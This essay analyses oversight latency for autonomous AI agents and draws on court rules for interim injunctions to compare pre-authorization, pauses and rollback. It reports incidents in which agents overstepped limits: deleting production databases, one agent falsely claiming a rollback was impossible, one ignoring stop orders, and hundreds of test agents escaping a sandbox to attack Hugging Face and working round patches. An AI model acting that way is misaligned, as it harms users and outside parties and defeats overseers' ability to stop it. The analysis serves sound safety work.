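# Oversight latency for autonomous AI agents and what interim court orders can teach about it

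## What is oversight latency, and why compare it with court orders?

Oversight latency is the time from an AI agent's action until a reviewer can notice it, judge it, and make a stop or correction take effect. It matters because agents act quickly, often many times in a row, and some of their actions can't be undone. Courts have faced a similar problem for at least two centuries. A lawsuit over a house can last for years, and the house may be demolished before the case ends. Courts therefore issue temporary orders that preserve the existing situation, and they have rules for issuing them before anyone knows which side is right.

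### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, in software or in the physical world, often without a person's input at each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts agents with AI systems that answer one request at a time. Agents plan, use outside tools and adapt over long sequences of actions. The paper opens with an office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and sold metal cubes below cost. When Anthropic repeated the experiment at the Wall Street Journal, the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but the losses came from a series of small actions rather than a single bad answer that somebody could have read and rejected.

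Each of those small actions is a tool call, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. The model at the core of an agent only produces output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that when a model is asked to send an email, it emits a request, and a surrounding program with access to the email account sends the message. This matters for supervision because the program is conventional software, and whoever controls it can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model produces.

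*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that developers can avoid the problem by testing an agent thoroughly beforehand and reading its results afterwards. Developers build agents to be flexible, so they cannot list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Reviewing the final output also does not reliably reveal errors made along the way. A person or an automated monitor therefore has to judge the agent while it runs, which takes time.

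### The parts of the delay

Oversight latency has three parts. The time to notice runs from the agent's action until an alert or log entry brings it to a reviewer's attention. The time to decide runs from then until the reviewer has understood the action and chosen a response. The time to take effect runs from that choice until the agent has stopped or the correction has gone through.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophes, uses a nearly identical sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) but adds that the steps can overlap. An automated limit can halt an agent at a warning sign before any person understands the cause, and some safeguards block a hazardous action without detecting anything.

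Different measures shorten different parts. Better monitoring, for example, shortens only the time to notice. The time to decide depends heavily on whether the reviewer is able and willing to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what a reviewer needs: permission to intervene, relevant expertise, willingness, a correct picture of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination among them. If an alert reaches someone without permission to act, nothing happens until it reaches someone else. The time to take effect is the easiest part to overlook. Perez points out that when an operator stops a model from producing more output, other programs may still carry out the instructions it has already issued.

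How much oversight latency matters depends on how long the action's effects take to become permanent. Until then, a reviewer can still prevent or reverse them, but afterward the reviewer can only limit further damage and compensate for what has happened.

"Oversight latency" is not a settled term. The nearest published term seems to be "intervention latency", from Raftari (2026), *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a conceptual paper on recent security incidents. Raftari uses it for cases where an agent can reach an outside target before the alert, the reviewer's decision and the stop mechanism can take effect. He proposes a test that compares the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time that the alert and the stop take, under a realistic workload that includes several agent runs at once. Using the shortest time makes the test demanding, which is right because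 an average would hide cases too fast for any reviewer to catch.

How quickly an action becomes permanent varies greatly from one tool call to the next. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies financial transactions, data deletion and sent communications as irreversible, and work inside a sandbox (a test environment isolated from real systems) as reversible. Actions that go through another company's software fall in between, because whether they can be undone depends on that company.

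These categories are not entirely fixed. A bank can hold a transfer for a day before completing it, and a storage service can keep a deleted file for a month. An organisation that cannot speed up its reviews may still be able to delay an action's consequences. Perez proposes that the law require such delays when an action's potential harm justifies the wait, so that an authorized person has time to intervene before the effect becomes irreversible. The proposal allows exceptions where delay is itself dangerous.

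### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an agent makes one tool call every 3 seconds, and that noticing a problem, deciding what to do and making a stop take effect require 10 minutes in all. Ten minutes is 600 seconds, so the agent makes 200 further calls before the stop arrives. The general formula is simple:

*actions before the stop = number of agents × oversight latency ÷ time between actions*

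With 50 such agents running at once, the figure is 10,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes how activity compounds with the number of agents, while the people watching them have limited attention.

The figure of 10,000 calls could be too low because it assumes that a single review stops all 50 agents together, as it might if they shared one fault and one off switch. If each agent needs its own ten-minute review and one person does them in turn, the agents make 255,000 calls in total. The first makes 200 before the reviewer stops it, the second makes 400, and the fiftieth, which waits more than eight hours, makes 10,000 on its own.

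The calculation measures exposure, meaning how much an agent can do before supervision has any effect on it. It doesn't measure harm. Most of the 10,000 calls might be harmless, and if a thirty-minute hold applied to all of them, a reviewer who needed ten minutes could still cancel every one. Dividing the ten minutes into parts also shows which delays are most worth reducing. If noticing takes six minutes, deciding three and stopping one, a reviewer who decided instantly would still let 140 calls per agent through.

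Railways faced an earlier version of this problem, which Perez recounts. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, when a train stopped on the line, its guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver in time to brake. Rules could not shorten the distance a train needed to stop at a given speed, so they had to place the warning far enough away or limit speed. As trains ran faster, the walk became too long to be practical, and railways turned to radio, telephones and a clip that set the signals to danger automatically. The equivalent of a speed limit for an agent would be a cap on its rate of action. At one call a minute, the agent in the illustration would make 10 calls during the review instead of 200. It would also take twenty times as long to finish its work, so few people would want that cap on everything.

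### Three ways of supervising a fast agent

Pre-authorization means giving permission before an action, either for that action alone or for a defined class of actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, describes a version of the second kind, in which the agent does routine work inside a declared "envelope" and needs human review before certain predefined actions. An action that needs individual approval is not taken until someone approves it, so review delays the work, but the action causes no harm in the meantime.

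A pause temporarily stops one action, one agent or a group of agents while someone decides what to do. A reviewer can order a pause before knowing whether anything is wrong, but it has to arrive in time.

Rollback returns a system to its state before an action, for example by restoring a database from a saved copy. If an action can't be reversed this way, a compensating action may offset it, as a refund offsets a payment. This approach lets the agent run at full speed, but it works only if the damage can still be repaired when someone finds it.

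### What courts do before they have decided

In a civil lawsuit, the plaintiff claims that the defendant has broken the law or violated the plaintiff's rights, and asks a court for a remedy. The remedy may be money or an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. The two sides gather evidence and argue, and the court eventually gives a final judgment on the merits, meaning who is legally in the right, but a great deal can happen before then.

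American federal courts have two kinds of order for this interval, which Bray (2026) distinguishes in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies. It lasts a short time and requires less evidence, and a judge can issue it without hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and can last until the final judgment. Both restrict what someone may do before any court has found that the person did anything wrong. Bray calls this use of coercive power unusual, and it is why courts require more than a plausible complaint before they grant either order.

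The main justification for interim orders is that a party may otherwise use the delay to make the final judgment pointless. Bray's examples include a defendant who sells the disputed pet, tears down the disputed house or exports the disputed Vermeer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas similarly says that the order prevents irreparable harm so that the court can still "render a meaningful decision after a trial on the merits".

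A dispute over automated software that Perez describes shows how long the interval can be. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, blocked a company called hiQ from using a program to collect data from its pages. hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court upheld the injunction twice. More than five years after the dispute began, the trial court ruled that LinkedIn's contractual ban on such collection was enforceable, and the parties agreed to a permanent injunction against hiQ. The later outcome rested on contract terms and a settlement, so it does not prove the first order wrong, but for years the interim order determined what both companies could do.

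### Too early or too late

A judge who waits before ruling will usually know more but may be able to do less. Bray quotes the legal scholar and judge Richard Posner, who wrote that a judge facing a request for an interim order must "rule in a hurry, on the basis of incomplete information", with a high risk of error. But an order forbidding publication of a trade secret is useless once the defendant has published it. In a case Perez describes, the English High Court forbade further distribution of intimate images taken from a woman's missing phone. The order could still restrain new copies, but it could not undo the disclosures already made.

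The person supervising an agent is in much the same position. After three seconds, they may have seen only one odd tool call, with no explanation. After ten minutes they have a fuller record, but in the illustration the agent has made 199 more calls. Stopping the agent at once could interrupt legitimate work, perhaps partway through a task that is worse left half done, but waiting could let the effects become permanent before the supervisor acts.

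Brooks (2023), in *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies*, disputes that uncertainty sets interim decisions apart, because judges are often unsure of the merits even after a final hearing. The objection also applies to agents, since a reviewer with a complete log may still be unable to tell whether an unusual transfer was a mistake. A delay that yields no new information has no benefit. But the trade-off remains, because in many cases the later decision is better informed and harm can occur before it is made.

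Courts can also ease the dilemma by making interim orders provisional. As Bray stresses, a judge can grant an order for a day or a week, then change or withdraw it as the evidence comes in. A pause can work the same way. An operator can freeze one account for a few minutes, check it, and release it, but cannot revisit the approval of a payment in this way once the payment has settled.

### Who has made the comparison before

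*The Law of Stop*, by Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, comes closest to this comparison. It treats court injunctions and the halting of AI agents as parts of one subject, and Perez deserves credit for joining them. Perez also acknowledges that even a fast judge cannot eliminate the time it takes to detect a threat, find a way to intervene and obtain an order. An agent's supervisor faces essentially the same three delays, and they make a court useless against an agent that acts every three seconds.

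The reasoning judges use might carry over to AI agents. Perez concentrates on administrative law and on who may order a halt, on what evidence, and how operation may resume. The rules for interim orders address the narrower problem of what to do in the meantime when acting and waiting can each cause irreparable harm. Using them to choose between pre-authorization, pause and rollback is an inference from legal and technical literatures that seldom cite each other. The analogy could fail if software has no counterpart to the conditions that make interim orders workable, such as an identifiable defendant who can be made to pay and a judge who hears both sides.

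## How far do AI agents outrun the people who supervise them?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. At one tool call every 3 seconds, the invented pace in the earlier illustration, a 45-second turn contains about 15 calls, few enough for a user to read through afterwards.

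The rare long turns matter more for oversight. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. At the same pace, a 45-minute turn contains 900 calls. The percentile grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that part of the growth came from users trusting the agent more and giving it harder work. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. The data are almost a year old, and the longest turns have probably lengthened again.

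Turn length measures how long an agent runs before something stops it, but not how closely anyone was watching, so it is not a measure of oversight latency. A user who watches every step of a 45-minute turn may catch a mistake within seconds, while one who starts a short turn and leaves may not find the mistake until the next morning.

### What experienced users do differently

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

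That is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions only partly support it. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented real damage, but most of the categories describe ordinary management of work. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

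Human involvement also declines as tasks get more complex. Anthropic examined tool calls that other companies' software made through its models, and found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The agent partly compensates by stopping itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When an agent stops to ask, nobody has to notice a problem first, but this helps only if the agent is uncertain at the right moments.

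Only 0.8% of the study's 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. At the same rate, about 80 of the 10,000 calls in the earlier illustration would be irreversible. The share will vary a lot with the job. Nearly half the sampled calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test and revert a change. An agent that sends customer emails all day would presumably have a far higher share. Anthropic also looked at each call in isolation, so it could not see whether a series of individually reversible steps added up to something permanent.

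### Nine seconds, ten minutes, two days

PocketOS makes the software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane gives an unusually precise account of the data loss, which happened on a Friday afternoon that the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates to 24 April 2026. A coding agent (the Cursor tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

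Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and customers were arriving to collect their cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane was in touch with Cooper on Sunday and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes.

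The slow correction did the damage here. A faster stop would not have helped, because the single harmful action was over before anyone could have read an alert. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion through the API, which the agent used, took effect at once. If the 48-hour window had covered both routes, Crane's ten minutes would have been more than enough. Railway has since extended the window to API deletions.

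Railway also already had off-site copies of the data, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. It therefore seems to have taken most of the two days to reach someone who knew about the copies and could restore the data. The accounts don't fully explain the wait, since Crane quotes a reply from Cooper to his first alert, while Cooper counts the 30 minutes from when they connected.

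A deletion nine months earlier went much the same way, though its timing is less clear. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented changes to live systems. Lemkin's post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, places the deletion at the end of the previous day's work. Tom's Hardware reports that he discovered it the day after it happened. He may therefore have noticed within minutes or only after a night.

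The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data, according to Jack Vanlightly's *Remediation*. The avoidable part of this delay was therefore the time taken to decide, and it could easily have been much longer, because the agent that caused the damage was also his source of information about how to repair it. In both cases, the owner had reason to believe for a while that recoverable data was permanently lost.

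### When the stop order does not work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on a computer at her home and had access to her email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting the inbox anyway, and she saw it happening. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to the loss of her instruction to wait when the agent's software compressed the earlier conversation, which it may do in a long session to make room for more.

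According to Tom's Hardware, Yue twice told the agent to stop, in different words, but it kept deleting mail. She could not halt it from her phone, and described running to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Fortune, 2026). The agent stopped only after she had shut down all the relevant processes on the machine. The order of events is clear, but the exact timing and how much of the mail she recovered are not.

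Nearly all of the damaging delay in this case was in the time to take effect. Yue noticed promptly and had no doubt about what to do. But the messages she sent from her phone were only more text for the model to process, like her original instruction. Shutting down the processes acted on the program carrying out the deletions. This closely matches Perez's distinction between halting a model's output and halting the software around it. Faster detection would have saved very little of the inbox, but a stop control on Yue's phone that acted on the program itself would probably have saved much of it.

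### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Each of those incidents involved one agent and one user. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment it intended to keep isolated.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers, from the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction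 of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That averages one action every 22 seconds.

How OpenAI detected the attack was outside the METR investigation. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days before containment |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an earlier run of the same test; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 23 |
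| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert leads responders to take a compromised internal service offline | 15 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | 12 |
| 11 July | The compromise of Hugging Face's live systems begins | 9 |
| 13 July | The compromise ends | 7 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | 1 |
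| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion and begins containment | 0 |

The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came eleven days after the agents first accessed the internet and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face was quicker. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, in a statement quoted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said it had detected the attack "earlier this week", which means at most five days after the compromise began. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts had picked it up. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

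Inadequate monitoring explains the attack itself, as Forlini (2026) argues in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but it does not fully explain the delay in the weeks before. On 27 June the monitoring worked, raising an alert a day after agents had compromised the internal service. Responders traced the alert to the test, and the staff on call judged that the run could continue. An internal team had also seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the significance of this communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This part of the delay counts as time to decide, because some people in the company had noticed the behaviour but what they knew did not reach those who could have acted on it.

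It's harder to say whether a stop on 27 June would have prevented the attack. When responders did intervene, on 5 July, they took the compromised service offline and fixed the weakness they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way out. A longer halt might have given OpenAI time to understand what the agents had been doing, but after a short halt on 27 June, agents could have found another way out, as they did in July.

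Containment also took time. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and later that day they blocked the test from running. OpenAI had shut down all known workloads using that family of research models by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Some of this was precaution, but the risk had not ended with the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, the day of the alert, agents in OpenAI's test environment were gaining administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, but this could not undo the agents' downloading of four private code repositories.

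OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products, which it had not applied in these tests, would have detected the incident. It later ran its automated reviewer over records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If so, the eleven days had more to do with where OpenAI chose to monitor than with how fast monitoring can be. But a flag still has to get the agent stopped, and the June alert did not.

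Understanding what the agents had done was slow, even with all the records. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face also used language models to analyse its log of the attack. A person on call who has to decide within minutes can't be expected to read such a record unaided, so the time to decide will depend largely on how good the automated summaries are.

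### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

These cases don't show how often agents cause harm or how long oversight usually takes, because they are not a representative sample. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views and Yue's nearly 10 million, while a user who loses a folder and restores it from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS summarizes press reporting, so it has the same bias. AI companies hold better records, but The Decoder reports that METR was still urging them to log such incidents systematically after the Hugging Face attack, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major companies.

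The selection distorts the delays as well as the count. If a supervisor stops an agent within seconds, there is usually no harm to report, so quick interventions rarely appear. Harm that nobody has noticed, which has the longest delays, doesn't appear either. Public incidents therefore come from somewhere in the middle, and their average delay is a poor guide to the shortest and longest delays.

There is also no agreed unit to count. The Hugging Face intrusion could be counted as one incident, 700 misbehaving agents or 17,600 harmful actions. To get a rate, that count has to be divided by all the agent activity that could have gone wrong, a total that is enormous and mostly private. In a later study of about 235,000 Claude Code users, Anthropic put average use at 20 hours a week. At that average, the people in the study alone would account for 4.7 million hours a week on this one product.

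To calculate a rate, researchers would need logs from a defined group of agents, including the sessions in which nothing happened. To measure oversight latency, they would also need separate timings for noticing a problem, deciding how to respond, and the response taking effect. Among the single-agent cases, Crane's account comes closest to providing these timings, and only because he wrote down the times himself.

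## When will a court stop someone before the case is decided?

An alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, and they had to decide whether to stop a test before they understood what its agents were doing. Judges regularly face the same kind of decision, and American federal courts have a standard set of four questions for making it. The case usually cited for them is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a Supreme Court case about naval sonar.

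### The four questions

In early 2007 the U.S. Navy began a series of 14 training exercises off southern California. Crews practised finding quiet diesel-electric submarines with sonar that sends out pulses of sound. At least 37 species of marine mammal live there, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued with several others to restrict the sonar. They argued that the Navy should first have written an environmental impact statement, the detailed study that federal agencies must prepare before major actions with significant effects on the environment. The Navy had written only a shorter assessment, in which it predicted no significant effects.

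The trial judge first barred the Navy from using the sonar in its remaining exercises. An appeals court found a total ban too broad, so in January 2008 the judge replaced it with six restrictions, and the Navy contested two of them. One required the Navy to switch the sonar off when lookouts spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards of a ship, up from the Navy's existing limit of 200 yards. The other required it to cut the sonar's power by 75% when temperature differences in the water made sound travel unusually far.

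The Supreme Court threw out both restrictions in November 2008. It held that to obtain a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win on the merits, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of equities (the harm from granting the order weighed against the harm from refusing it) favours the plaintiff, and that the order is in the public interest.

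The lower courts had predicted that the plaintiffs would win on the merits, and the Navy was by then preparing the full statement. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the plaintiffs were likely to win, because the other factors were enough to settle the case. But the majority observed that a win would have entitled them to the statement, not to an end to the training, so there was little basis for restricting the training in the meantime. Justice Ginsburg made the strong point in dissent that the Navy expected to finish the statement in January 2009, a month after the last exercise and too late to influence any of the exercises.

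Irreparable harm is, roughly, harm that a later judgment could not adequately put right. The lower courts had allowed a plaintiff with a strong case to show only a possibility of such harm. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and required that the harm be likely. The Navy's own assessment predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and about 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. The Navy replied that these figures erred on the side of caution, and that in 40 years of training nobody had documented a sonar injury in those waters. The plaintiffs pointed out that beaked whales dive deep and spend little time at the surface, so the Navy might not notice if it injured them.

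Justice Breyer, who agreed that the two restrictions should be lifted, pointed out that the figure of 564 injuries was for the exercises as the Navy had first planned them. The Navy had since stopped contesting four other restrictions, including a 12-mile exclusion zone along the coast, and nobody had estimated how much harm would remain with those in place. The case for an order depends on how much harm it would prevent beyond what existing safeguards already prevent. Likewise, if a bank already holds an agent's transfers for a day, stopping the agent within seconds prevents much less harm than the size of the transfers suggests.

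The Navy had specific evidence on the balance of equities. Moving the shutdown line from 200 to 2,200 yards made the shutdown area around each ship 121 times as large. Senior officers also said that a single shutdown could waste several days, because training scenarios took that long to develop. The trial judge had weighed the hardships in one sentence and repeated it almost word for word in the second order. Breyer thought this failure to explain was particularly important.

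The public interest covers people outside the lawsuit. In *Winter*, they were the people of the country the Navy defends, and the majority did not think it was a close question where the public interest lay. In the PocketOS incident, the outsiders included the rental businesses' customers, whom a supervisor would overlook if they considered only the agent's owner.

Someone watching an agent in real time would find these requirements hard to meet. Just after an unusual tool call, a supervisor can often say that something may be wrong, but not that it probably is. If every stop required proof of a probable violation, many would come too late.

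### When a serious question is enough

Some courts accept a weaker showing on the merits. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, uses a sliding scale, on which a strong showing on one factor can offset a weaker one on another. In *Whitfield v. Mullin* (2026), Daryl Whitfield, an import specialist with several disabilities from his military service, sued over an order to return to the office full time. He asked for an injunction letting him work from home while the case was pending, and the trial judge refused because Whitfield had not shown he was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back. Whitfield needed to show only "serious questions" on the merits if the balance of hardships tipped sharply in his favour and he met the other requirements.

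Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent's payment is mistaken. A mistake isn't likely, but there is certainly a serious question. If the money couldn't be recovered and a delay would do little harm, the sliding scale supports holding the payment. Some cases fail even this lower standard. In June the Ninth Circuit (2026) reviewed an injunction that unions had won against an executive order and found that the unions had shown neither a likelihood of success nor serious questions.

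Ginsburg wrote in *Winter* that the Supreme Court had never rejected the sliding scale, but a minority of appeals courts have abandoned it since that decision, according to Lynch's *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*. The Ninth Circuit kept a version that relaxes only the required showing on the merits, so a plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

In *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that even a government agency seeking an interim order must make a clear showing on the four *Winter* factors, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Starbucks had fired several workers who were organising a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labour law, asked a court to reinstate them during its own proceedings, which take years. Some appeals courts granted such requests if the Board showed "reasonable cause" to believe that the employer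 had broken the law, which could mean no more than a legal theory that was "substantial and not frivolous". The Supreme Court rejected that test. It did not decide whether strength on one factor can offset weakness on another, so the Ninth Circuit could still apply its sliding scale in 2026.

An automated monitor's alert resembles the Board's request in *Starbucks*. The majority would not defer to the Board because the request contained only the preliminary views of the staff who had investigated and brought the complaint. A monitor also raises its alert before anyone has heard the other side. If any plausible alert justified a long shutdown, whoever set the monitor's threshold would in effect decide which agents could run. But Justice Jackson, who disagreed with part of the ruling, stressed the harm delay can do, noting that the workers' case was still pending more than two years after the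 firings. An alert may justify pausing an agent for a minute while someone reads the log, even if it can't justify stopping the agent for a week.

The outcome in *Whitfield* also depended on the difference between ordering someone to refrain and ordering someone to act. Courts require a stronger case for an order to act, because it goes well beyond preserving the existing situation. The trial judge applied that stricter standard to Whitfield. The appeals court disagreed, because the existing situation meant the last one that nobody had contested. Whitfield had objected before his team resumed in-person work, so the last uncontested situation was fully remote work, and he was only asking to keep it.

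A supervisor could make a similar distinction between blocking an agent's next write to a database, which leaves the database as it is, and reversing the agent's last hundred changes. Reversal should require better evidence because it alters the database again and may destroy legitimate work.

### The English order of questions

English courts start from the lower threshold. In *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), American Cyanamid held a patent on absorbable surgical sutures and wanted to keep Ethicon from launching a competing product in Britain before the trial. The first judge granted an interim injunction, the Court of Appeal lifted it, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, restored it. The Lords set out a sequence of questions:

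1. Is there a serious question to be tried? If not, the judge refuses the order.
2. Would money adequately compensate the claimant for harm suffered before the trial? If so, the judge will normally refuse.
3. If money would not be adequate, could the claimant's promise to pay damages protect the defendant if the order proves wrong? If so, the case for granting it is strong.
4. If there is doubt about either side's protection, where does the balance of convenience lie?
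5. If the balance is even, the judge should lean towards preserving the status quo.

In this sequence a judge can often reach a decision without predicting who will win. This helps early in a case, when the evidence is mostly written statements that nobody has tested by cross-examination.

Bray recommends something similar for American courts. He would require a serious question on the merits but not treat it as enough, and would have judges concentrate on the harms from acting and not acting. He argues that early predictions of the merits are especially prone to error, and that a judge who has announced one tends to stick to it. Current practice seems to be moving the other way. Bray (2024) observed in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* that courts are increasingly reducing the four factors to the merits alone.

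For fast agents, the English order of questions looks more practical than a test that requires a probable win. A supervisor can often tell at once whether a tool call deletes data or only reads it, but may need much longer to work out why the agent made it. Asking first whether the effect could be repaired uses what the supervisor already knows. An on-call engineer who has dismissed an alert as harmless may also tend to stick to that early view.

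### Matching the procedure to the urgency

How much courts require also depends on how long an order will last. The last column of this table is an inference from the legal rules, not an established practice.

| Order | What the judge needs | Duration | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative stay | A quick view of which mistake would be worse | Until the judges can rule on a proper request | An automatic hold of seconds or minutes after an alert |
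| Temporary restraining order without notice | Specific facts showing immediate irreparable harm before the other side can respond | Up to 14 days, unless extended | A pause that a reviewer orders before consulting the agent's owner |
| Preliminary injunction | Notice to the other side and a showing on the four factors | Usually until final judgment | A longer restriction, imposed after the owner has responded |

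Federal Rule 65(b) governs restraining orders without notice. The applicant must provide specific facts in a sworn statement, and their lawyer must certify any efforts to notify the other side, or why notice should not be required. The judge must record the date and hour of the order, the harm it addresses, and the reason for acting without notice. The order expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge has good cause to extend it for a similar period or the other side agrees to a longer one. The judge must hold a hearing on the preliminary injunction as early as possible. In the meantime, the restrained party can ask the judge to change or end the order, usually on two days' notice.

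An administrative stay comes at a different stage, usually during an appeal. A stay suspends another court's order, and an administrative stay does so only to give judges time to think. In February 2024 a trial judge blocked S.B. 4, a new Texas law under which the state could arrest and remove noncitizens. Texas appealed, and the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, issued an administrative stay of the judge's order in one sentence, without giving reasons.

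In *United States v. Texas*, Barrett (2024) cited the legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky's 2022 article *Administrative Stays* and described administrative stays as a way to freeze proceedings until judges can rule on an urgent request. Barrett said they are not "value neutral", because choosing to freeze something reflects a first judgment about which mistake would do more damage in the meantime. She did not want a fixed test for such a short-term tool, but said a stay should last no longer than judges need to make an intelligent decision.

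That limit may be hard to enforce. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in the same case, listed five earlier administrative stays in the Fifth Circuit that lasted between 41 and 85 days. She would have required every such stay to have a time limit and preserve the status quo. Barrett called the status quo a "tricky metric" because it could mean the situation before Texas passed the law, before the lawsuit or before the appeal.

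The stay suspended the judge's order blocking the new law, which let the law operate. A company could make the same mistake with an agent if an engineer suspended a block on the agent's access while colleagues discussed whether the block was justified. The agent would keep running without that safeguard.

### What a supervisor could borrow

The most useful feature is a threshold for intervening that rises with the length of the stop and the harm it would cause. A brief hold might need only a credible alert and a harm that could soon become permanent. A stop lasting days should need evidence that the agent has probably exceeded its permission. Under this rule, OpenAI's staff would have asked on 27 June whether a short stop would do more harm than wrongly letting the agent continue. Since the run was a test, the stop would presumably have done little harm.

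A narrower restriction does less harm to the party it restrains. The Navy's own rules required it to reduce sonar power by 6 decibels when a marine mammal came within 1,000 yards, reduce it by 10 within 500, and switch the sonar off within 200. While the Supreme Court considered *Winter*, an appeals court also relaxed the contested 2,200-yard rule so that, at critical points in an exercise, the Navy could keep the sonar on and reduce its power according to how close the animal was. A supervisor could likewise slow an agent down, then require approval for deletions and payments, and stop it entirely only if those measures fail. But an agent may look for ways around a restriction, as OpenAI's did in July, so a narrow pause is safe only if the agent can't evade it.

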